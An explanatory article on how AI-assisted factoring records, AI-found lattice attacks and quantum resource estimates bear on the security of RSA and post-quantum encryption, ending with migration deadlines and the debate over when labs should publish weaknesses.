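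RSA still protects much of online banking and the web, but with longer numbers, usually 2,048 bits (617 digits). In September 2026, AI coding agents helped set two factoring records, the larger for an 896-bit number. By the standard formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work, and nobody has published a classical method that comes close to closing that gap.

### From two primes to a key

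Suppose somebody wants to receive secret messages. They pick two primes, say 3 and 11, and publish the product, 33, along with a public exponent, here 3. A sender turns the message into a number below 33, say 4, and raises it to the third power. That gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, so the sender transmits 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

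The recipient works out the 7 from the primes 3 and 11 and keeps it secret. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The secret number times the public exponent, 3, must be one more than a multiple of 20, and 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7 too. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but no known classical program can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

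RSA relies on the unproven assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. In a survey of factoring methods, the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra wrote that the only evidence for this is that people have failed to find a fast and practical method.

### What went wrong with the 1977 estimate

Rivest's estimate was too high by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁶. The 1994 team had about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers, and did roughly 5,000 MIPS-years of work. A MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second, a typical speed for a good computer in 1977. One such computer would have needed 5,000 years using the 1994 method.

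Better algorithms therefore cut the time from 40 quadrillion years to 5,000, a factor of 8 trillion. More and faster computers cut it from 5,000 years to eight months, a factor of 7,500. If Rivest assumed a faster machine, the algorithms' share was larger.

Much of the better mathematics existed almost as soon as the estimate appeared. In February 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their full description of RSA, with a table of running times based on a faster factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. The formula behind that table gives about 20,000 years to factor the 129-digit number at a million steps per second. The previous summer's estimate was 2 trillion times as long.

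### How a sieve factors a number

The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, which the mathematician Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, when divided by 1,649, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. The product 41 × 43 leaves 114, and 114 − 80 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. The other factor is 97.

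The remainders 32 and 200 are useful because their only prime factors are 2 and 5, which makes it easy to see that multiplying them gives a square. For a long number, a program has to collect millions or billions of such cases, called relations. It then solves a very large system of equations to find a combination whose product is a square.

The number field sieve, developed around 1990, uses more advanced algebra to keep the numbers it checks small, which makes them more likely to have only small prime factors. In 1996 it factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time the 129-digit one had taken. In August 1999 Cavallar and colleagues (2000) used it to factor a 512-bit number, then a common key length. The sieve is still the most efficient classical algorithm known, according to *Integer Factorization via Tensor Network Schnorr’s Sieving* (2024).

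Mathematicians compare such methods using the notation in Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*:

L[a, b] = exp(b × (ln N)ᵃ × (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

where N is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. The quadratic sieve takes about L[1/2, 1] steps. The number field sieve takes about L[1/3, 1.923], where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. Both formulas ignore lower-order terms. For the 129-digit number they give almost the same result, but for a 2,048-bit number the number field sieve needs about 800 million times fewer steps.

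For an 896-bit number, ln N is 896 × 0.6931 = 621.1, and ln ln N is 6.431. The cube root of 621.1 is 8.532, and 6.431 to the power 2/3 is 3.458, so the exponent is

1.923 × 8.532 × 3.458 = 56.74

The same calculation gives 60.14 for 1,024 bits and 81.02 for 2,048 bits. Going from 896 to 1,024 bits therefore multiplies the work by e^(60.14 − 56.74) = e^3.40, or about 30, and going to 2,048 bits instead multiplies it by e^24.28, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁰.

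| Length in bits | First publicly factored | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1999 | 1/250,000 |
| 768 | 2009 | 1/41 |
| 829 | 2020 | 1/7 |
| 862 | September 2026 | 2/5 |
| 896 | September 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 | not yet | 30 |
| 2,048 | not yet | 35 billion |

At around 900 bits, the work of factoring a number doubles with roughly every 26 extra bits, whereas with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for an n-bit number, it would double with every extra bit.

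The formula has been fairly accurate for small increases in size. It predicts that factoring an 829-bit number should take 2.7 times as much work as factoring a 795-bit one. SoylentNews reports that the 795-bit number took 900 core-years (one processor core running for a year), and Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports about 2,700 for the 829-bit one. The formula is less reliable when extended to 2,048 bits. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses different equations and estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 10¹⁰ times as much work as an 862-bit one, whereas the plain formula gives 9 × 10¹⁰.

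### What the AI agents did

The 829-bit record stood for more than six years. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, finished factoring an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. He used the number field sieve and CADO-NFS, the open-source program also used for the 2020 record. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped him write and speed up code that moved the heaviest calculations to graphics chips. They also helped tune the settings and organise the runs.

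The program collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the system of equations had about 656 million rows. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days, more than three quarters of them for sieving, and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Because many chips ran in parallel, the main calculation took two weeks.

Lu said he had found no new mathematical attack. He estimated that his version made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known before. That figure combines the agents' work with the switch to graphics chips, so it doesn't measure what AI alone contributed. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that he expected the 862-bit number to take roughly three times as much computing as the 829-bit one. He called Lu's feat "certainly feasible" (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

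Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number with help from Claude. He used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,”* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that the job took about ten days and produced no faster way to break modern encryption.

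By the formula, the same chips would need about ten months to factor a 1,024-bit number and about a billion years to factor a 2,048-bit one. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need about 20 million years for the longer number. Spiropulu and Neven, the physicists who argue for quantum computers, give a figure of trillions of years for a classical supercomputer. 20 million years is much less, but no more practical. Lu's costs scale up to about $32 million for 1,024 bits and $37 quadrillion for 2,048, the latter being roughly 300 times the world's annual economic output. Engineers would need about eleven more tenfold savings like Lu's to factor a 2,048-bit number for what he spent.

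The two records also did not put factoring ahead of its earlier pace. Between 1999 and 2020 the record rose by 317 bits, or about 15 a year. At that rate, it would have passed 900 bits by September 2026. The agents made catching up much faster, and they let one engineer lead a project that had previously taken an international team and tens of thousands of machines. This matters to anyone still relying on 1,024-bit keys, because more organisations can now afford an attack. But cryptographers had already expected those keys to be broken. By the mid-2000s they broadly agreed that a purpose-built machine costing well under a billion dollars could break one within a year.

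### New attacks on 1,024-bit RSA

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two results on 1,024-bit RSA that went beyond engineering. Its AI agents found them under expert supervision, in work with the University of California San Diego and the French research institute Inria. One result shows that, under certain conditions, an older safeguard for digital signatures gives much less protection than people had thought. The other is a better algorithm for factoring many keys of the same length together. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that with this algorithm, factoring each additional 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times less computation on average than with earlier techniques, and that neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

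In September, researchers from the same two institutions had published a method for forging RSA signatures without factoring the key. Cryptographers had generally assumed that forging a signature was as hard as factoring. The researchers demonstrated the method on a 1,024-bit key, using about 1,380 core-years of computing. Factoring such a key with the same kind of hardware would take at least 500,000 core-years, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

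Tom's Hardware reports in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* that the method cuts the estimated work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ operations, a factor of about 4 million. But 2⁹⁰ is still about 33 million times what the researchers managed for 1,024 bits. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting most systems add, and the attacker must get the key's owner to process an enormous number of requests. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in a September 2026 post that the attack doesn't recover the private key or run in polynomial time.

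This attack was the largest published advance against RSA in 2026, at least under special conditions, and it used neither AI nor graphics chips. People wrote all the code by hand. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, said AI and graphics chips would "almost certainly" make the attack even cheaper.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Breaking 2,048-bit RSA with Shor's algorithm would take a far larger quantum computer than any that exists. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that it would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits but raised the running time to just under a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware, with an error in one out of a thousand operations, so the reduction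 in qubits came entirely from better methods and the longer running time.

Part of it came from overturning another supposed limit. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n error-corrected qubits, because the machine has to store an n-bit number while it calculates. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher reduced this to slightly more than n/2 by working with much smaller intermediate results. But their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of quantum operation, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut the 2 trillion by a factor of more than 100.

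The Oxford physicist Peter Leek thought in May 2025 that this was probably the last big improvement to Shor's algorithm itself. He expected better error correction to reduce the number of qubits further, and considered a four- or fivefold cut realistic (Rambler's *Взлом шифрования с помощью квантового компьютера оказался в 20 раз проще*). Several estimates in 2026 went well beyond that:

- In March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) arrived at about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for 2,048-bit RSA, using atoms held in place by lasers. The 10,000 in the title does not refer to this task.
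- In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposed several smaller atomic machines linked together.
- In October, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, or about 611,000 qubits for a run of an hour and a quarter.

Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) explains that the 2019 and 2026 estimates assume different kinds of machine, so the gap between them does not mean that hardware became a thousand times better. The lowest estimate comes from work led by Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits and has a commercial interest in a low figure. Cat qubits store information in light or microwaves in a way that strongly suppresses one type of error, the bit-flip. The estimate assumes that no bit-flips occur during the calculation,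 which would require each qubit to go about 100 years without one. The company has reported an average of 44 minutes between bit-flips for one of its qubits (UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*). If a bit-flip happens about once an hour, the requirement rises to about 45,000 qubits.

Even so, quantum computers look much closer than classical ones to breaking 2,048-bit RSA. By Gidney's estimate, the most conservative recent one, a quantum computer would need a few hundred times as many qubits as the largest machines have, and those qubits would need to be more reliable. The best published classical method would need tens of billions of times more computing than the current factoring record. Cheaper chips and better code help, but they would have to keep improving for a very long time.

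### Does Hassabis's conjecture threaten RSA?

Andersen Cheng argues in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* that AI could break RSA before quantum computers do. He starts from Hassabis's view that classical AI can solve many problems once thought to need a quantum computer, and from AlphaFold's success with proteins. Cheng founded and runs Post-Quantum, which sells replacements for RSA, so he gains if customers take the threat seriously.

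The conjecture gives little support to his argument, because it concerns patterns found in nature, and Hassabis concedes that factoring may need a quantum computer. AlphaFold's success doesn't extend to factoring, because nobody has found a way to learn a fast factoring rule from examples.

Cheng then makes a better argument that doesn't depend on the conjecture. He expects AI to act as a research assistant that searches decades of papers from many fields and helps an expert combine old ideas into a new attack. By late 2026 AI had done research of this sort, including DeepMind's algorithm for factoring keys in bulk and the crucial idea behind the faster method for 3SUM. Cheng worries that AI models may be too imprecise for work on encryption, but imprecision hardly matters for factoring, because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

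Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, goes further. He estimates that breaking public-key cryptography, which includes RSA, is no harder as pure mathematics than proving the Riemann hypothesis, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. An Anthropic model had proved the hypothesis the week before. His comparison is a reason to take the possibility of a new algorithm seriously. However, most mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so there was probably a proof to find, whereas nobody knows whether there is a fast classical way to factor for an AI to find.

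### Why the Riemann proof does not break RSA

The Riemann hypothesis describes how closely the number of primes up to any point follows a smooth formula. Breaking an RSA key requires finding two particular primes. Mathematicians have known since the 1890s roughly how many primes there are of any given length, and there are about 10³⁰⁵ of the 1,024-bit primes used in a typical key. A more precise count doesn't help an attacker find the right two. Analysts quoted in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) also say the proof does not itself provide a way to attack cryptography.

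A proof also doesn't make any existing program faster. If someone had devised a fast factoring method that works only if the hypothesis is true, attackers could already have used it without a proof. For example, Arjen Lenstra had shown that one factoring algorithm takes at most about L[1/2, 1] steps if a stronger version of the hypothesis holds. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance reached the same bound without that assumption.

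In November 2026 Google published a paper that, if its proof is correct, improves that guarantee for the first time in 34 years. Cogentic, a system of Google agents based on Gemini 4, produced the paper, which gives L[1/3, 105] as the expected number of steps in which a classical algorithm can factor any number. Google's researchers built the system and gave it the initial prompt, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google says the agents also completed a version of the proof for Lean, but it did not release those files with the paper, so outsiders could not yet check them. The number field sieve already has the same 1/3 in practice, but the estimate of its running time depends on unproven assumptions.

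The 105 makes the new guarantee useless for breaking keys. For a 2,048-bit number, the formula gives about 10¹⁹²¹ steps, while trying every possible factor would take at most about 10³⁰⁸. Ignoring lower-order terms, the new bound is better than the 1992 bound only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits. If the proof holds up, it is a real advance in what mathematicians can prove about factoring, but either way it doesn't affect how long RSA will last.

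In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA. No lab claimed this, and the result Anthropic published soon afterwards concerned a different kind of encryption. The public record may still be incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted an official warning in December.

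## What did AI find in the encryption built to resist quantum computers?

RSA's first replacements are already in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three in August 2024, about eight years after it began its search (FedScoop, *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*). Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the mathematics of lattices. The third uses different mathematics and serves as a backup.

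In July 2026 an Anthropic model badly weakened a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. In November another Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Neither result breaks anything in use, and the November algorithm would need a quantum computer far beyond anything people could build.

### Grids of points

A lattice is a regular grid of points that goes on forever. On a sheet of paper, two arrows can define one, for example (3, 1), meaning three squares right and one up, and (−1, 3). From any point, you can reach all the others by taking whole steps along these arrows, forwards or backwards. The arrows (13, 11) and (18, 16) produce exactly the same grid. But somebody who knows only those two can't easily see that the shortest step between points is (3, 1), which is three times the first arrow minus twice the second.

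Two classic lattice problems are finding the shortest step between grid points and finding the grid point closest to a spot off the grid. The US National Security Agency (NSA) traces the security of lattice encryption to these problems. A computer solves both instantly in two dimensions, but nobody has found an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions.

ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key for their communication, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on a related problem called Learning With Errors. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and only remainders on division by 17 count. Then 4x + 7y gives 13 and 9x + 2y gives 3, and anyone who sees both equations can find x and y with school algebra. If the owner of the secret instead publishes 14 and 2, each off by one, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, x = 5 and y = 4. The exact results form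 a point in a lattice and the published results form a point slightly off it, so recovering the secret means finding the lattice point closest to the published one. An attacker can try all 289 possible pairs when there are two unknowns, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns.

An ordinary lattice problem with 512 unknowns takes a table of 512 × 512 numbers, or 262,144. To save space, the standards use structured lattices, in which a small part of the table determines the rest. The table is divided into blocks, and each row of a block is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed, so 1, 2, 3, 4 is followed by −4, 1, 2, 3. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) gives the settings for the smallest version of ML-KEM. Its table has two rows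 of two blocks, each defined by 256 numbers, so 1,024 numbers determine the whole table.

Structure makes keys about ten times smaller, according to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), but they are still large. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes with elliptic curves, the other main basis of today's encryption, according to Patton and Schwabe's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). An attacker may also be able to exploit the structure.

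A method that solved random examples of Learning With Errors would also solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems. This rare property means that randomly chosen keys should not be unusually easy to crack. But nobody has proved that those worst cases are hard, for classical or quantum computers. Cryptographers assume it, as they do for the problem behind RSA. In 2024, a researcher named Chen challenged that assumption by claiming an efficient quantum attack. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, recounts that reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in the ninth step, where Chen wrongly treated a wave function as periodic.

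### HAWK and a weakened AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported the first AI results. The model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of working out how to turn one structured lattice so that it matches another. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattices that makes this easier, according to CyberScoop. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a private key:

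| Version | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

The attack still takes exponential time, and the two larger versions remain impractical to break. CyberScoop describes HAWK's effective key strength as cut in half, which would mean doubling the size of the keys, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. Still, small keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it. They had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after Anthropic published, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. HAWK had been open to attempts to break it since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

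The work took the model about 60 hours and an estimated $100,000 of computing. Willison (2026) reports that the people involved mainly prompted it to keep going and to look for something worth publishing. So AI can find weaknesses in lattice schemes that experts have missed for years, and exploiting this one doesn't require a quantum computer.

The AES result is less consequential. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for the shortest keys, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's attack works only on one of these shortened versions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the two results were very different in quality.

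### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems, including some variants of Learning With Errors, in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm can still be useless at practical sizes. For example, at n = 1,024, a hypothetical method that takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴ steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2¹⁰²⁴.

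| Size n | Exponential method | Quasi-polynomial method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |
| 1,048,576 | 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The second method is much better when n is large enough, but at n = 256 it is far worse than the method it was supposed to improve on. Anthropic's algorithm has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 leading cryptographers, assessed it the day the papers came out. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the panel found even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. (Some news reports gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of qubits.) For comparison, one 2019 design for breaking 2,048-bit RSA on a quantum computer needs about 3 billion (less than 2³²) of its most demanding operations. Older attacks on the lattice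 standards are also impractical, but they would take much less computing than the new one.

The design of the standards also helps. The new algorithm gains on older methods only as the blocks of the table get wider, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block at a width of 256 and get their extra strength from using more blocks. ML-KEM's three versions have two, three and four blocks per row, which gives them 512, 768 and 1,024 unknowns.

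MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, besides the attack, the set of papers shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Links between problems can make encryption more trustworthy. If any fast method for problem A would also give a fast method for problem B, and experts have long failed to solve B, then A is probably hard too. Anthropic says the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. Encryption based on those is slower and bulkier, but the new algorithm doesn't apply to it.

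Anthropic also looked for new ways to attack the standards with ordinary computers, and found none. Its main result is an algorithm that AI found for quantum computers, so it isn't evidence that AI can replace them. If later versions of the algorithm ever become practical, they will make quantum computers more valuable to an attacker.

Two other recent results follow the same pattern. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to lattices, and its author credits the main result to a conversation with ChatGPT in July. The algorithm doesn't break Learning With Errors, because it needs more copies of certain quantum states than anyone knows how to make from a Learning With Errors problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper of 23 November described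 how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

IT-Administrator mentions one exception, recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Attacks this slow are still far from practical.

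### Should anyone stop using lattices?

The CIRG advised organisations to keep replacing RSA with the new standards. Breaking RSA or elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than the lattice attack requires, so waiting would leave data with the weaker protection. NIST said on 3 December that it had reviewed the research and remained confident in its standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

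The CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, however, and says the question is whether improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break. Its members want NIST to standardise more schemes with different designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as calling its result "a limited signal" that structured lattices may turn out to have weaknesses.

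Scott Aaronson told AFP that an attacker would need a quantum computer that nobody has yet, though some people expect one within a few years. He was more worried about how fast AI is advancing, and said "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived unscathed.

### How a lattice result became an RSA rumour

Anthropic showed its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. News of the results spread among researchers after an MIT workshop on lattices that month, and soon became mixed with more alarming stories.

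Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 24 November Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He later added that a rumour is only a rumour. On 25 November he said he was virtually certain that the labs had results that would break some encryption in use, but that this was far short of a fast factoring method. On 27 November he correctly forecast a breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking that would not put deployed systems in imminent danger.

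Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of three breakthroughs. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* lists them as factoring, elliptic curves and a structured lattice problem called Ring-LWE. The third resembles what Anthropic published. Guillemet himself predicted that no attack on a classical computer would break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes people use. He gave no date or probability, so his prediction could be disproved but not confirmed.

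The CIRG's website appeared on the weekend of 28 and 29 November, with a list of eminent names and an entry for a forthcoming statement. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored the 896-bit number in September, posted a link to it with only the group's name, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). He later explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. The Straits Times reports that hours after the link went up, an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Then Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from a few people that 2,048-bit RSA had been broken.

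The link and the new title fitted a theoretical lattice result just as well as a broken RSA, but many people preferred the second, more frightening explanation. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims. Metz notes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

### The discoveries that nobody has published

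The rumours had some basis. Biometric Update reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices acknowledged that AI companies had made discoveries relevant to the security of some encryption now in use. The offices added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. No official has named the affected systems.

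This partly supports Aaronson's statement of 25 November, but it doesn't show that anyone can factor quickly. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested two explanations in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either a lab had found a faster classical method for factoring or for the related problem behind elliptic curves, or the lattice result had made the NSA generally uneasy. The British statement counts against the second explanation.

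Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, reports that the NSA's guidance doesn't mention a broken algorithm and suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. With the best published factoring method, a 3,072-bit key takes nearly 4 million times as much work to break as a 2,048-bit one. With a method whose running time grew with the cube of the key's length, it would take only 3.4 times as much, and the stopgap would be almost worthless. The advice therefore suggests that the NSA doesn't know of such a method, unless the guidance predates the discoveries or the agency is keeping quiet.

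### Planning without a date

Organisations have to decide when to replace their encryption without knowing when anyone will break it. Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule in a 2015 paper, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, which engineers still cite, for instance in *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a design for aircraft electronics. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to new encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. If

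x + y > z

then the organisation is already too late to protect some of its data.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs seven years to switch to new encryption, and its current encryption will be broken in 15. Records it sends in year seven, just before it finishes switching, must stay secret until year 32, but an eavesdropper who stored them can read them in year 15. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Switching overnight would protect everything the hospital sends from then on, but records intercepted the day before would still become readable ten years too early.

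Nobody knows z. A NIST official told AIwire (2024) that estimates of the time until a large enough quantum computer exists ran to 10 or 15 years, but that nobody could be certain. Mosca's rule is still useful because an organisation can find out x and y. Since nobody can rule out a break within the next 32 years, the hospital can apply the rule without forecasting the year.

Planners may not get a long warning either. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. Yet even conservative estimates in the article leave less than three years between the day quantum computers overtake classical ones at factoring and the day they break RSA. A new classical algorithm could come with no warning at all, since the machines to run it already exist. AI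 has made that possibility harder to dismiss, so z now depends on progress in classical algorithms as well as progress in quantum computing, which requires hardware that outsiders can watch being built.

For most signatures, x is close to zero, because signatures don't need to stay secret and forging one next decade won't undo a payment that a bank approved today. The switch only has to be finished before the old methods are broken. This may be why the US deadline for signatures falls a year after the one for agreeing on keys. The exception is firmware, the built-in software of a device. If a device can accept only updates signed with an old method, and will be in service for 20 years, that method has to stay secure for 20 years.

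Governments have set these deadlines:

| Country | Deadline | What should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | End of 2026 | A detailed plan for the switch |
| United Kingdom | 2028 | Initial planning |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | High-priority systems |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | Everything else |
| United States | End of 2030 | Key agreement in the most important federal systems |
| United States | End of 2031 | Signatures in those systems |
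| United States | 2035 | Remaining federal systems |

Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the British dates, and Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* gives the Australian one. The latest of these dates are not very cautious by Mosca's rule. A file that is sent through an old system in 2034 and must stay secret for 20 years is safe only if nobody breaks that system before 2054. NIST now plans to retire the old methods faster but has not given new dates.

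On 2 December, the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up at once. It asked them to list where they use vulnerable encryption and to move to its approved algorithms, which include lattice-based ones. It singled out firmware signatures and security chips, because an agency that buys the wrong hardware now may have to replace it later. Carter took the NSA's endorsement of lattices as a rebuke to anyone who had celebrated their downfall.

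About two thirds of the traffic on Cloudflare's network uses post-quantum encryption, according to Information Age, but many organisations have barely started switching. Jeffrey Hoffstein of Brown University, a pioneer of lattice encryption, told AFP that banks respond with "a big yawn" when he urges them to switch.

The CIRG recommends that organisations that do switch build systems in which engineers can replace a single algorithm quickly. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. By Patton and Schwabe's figures, adding an elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM increases the data sent by only about 3%. The addition guards against a classical attack on lattices, such as one that an AI might find, but not against a quantum attack, because a quantum computer would break the elliptic curve as well. Guarding against a quantum attack requires combining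 ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme. Besides ML-KEM, the Netherlands recommends FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, and Classic McEliece, which doesn't use lattices at all (GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists all three).

### When to publish a weakness

Delaying publication can clearly help when someone can act on the news. HAWK's designers had weeks to check the attack before the public saw it. The case for delay is stronger for widely used encryption, because replacing it takes years and an attacker could start immediately. Analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Straits Times, suspect that labs are withholding results with no publication date because the world couldn't make the repairs.

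With the lattice papers, by contrast, there was nothing to repair. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, said there was little reason to keep them secret for so long, and that even well-informed people had feared for RSA in the meantime. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an early copy, asked why people like him had to reassure the public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, puts more of the blame on the people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers. But Anthropic's two weeks of silence left plenty of room for speculation, and the company could have said in one sentence that the result did not concern RSA without helping attackers.

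Google had already taken a middle course in the spring of 2026, when it withheld an improved quantum attack but published a proof that the attack exists. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) reports that Cloudflare brought its own plans forward partly because of this. Defenders can therefore respond to a weakness without seeing the details. In its announcement of 2 December, the US disclosed less than Google had, telling organisations to hurry but not which of their systems to worry about.

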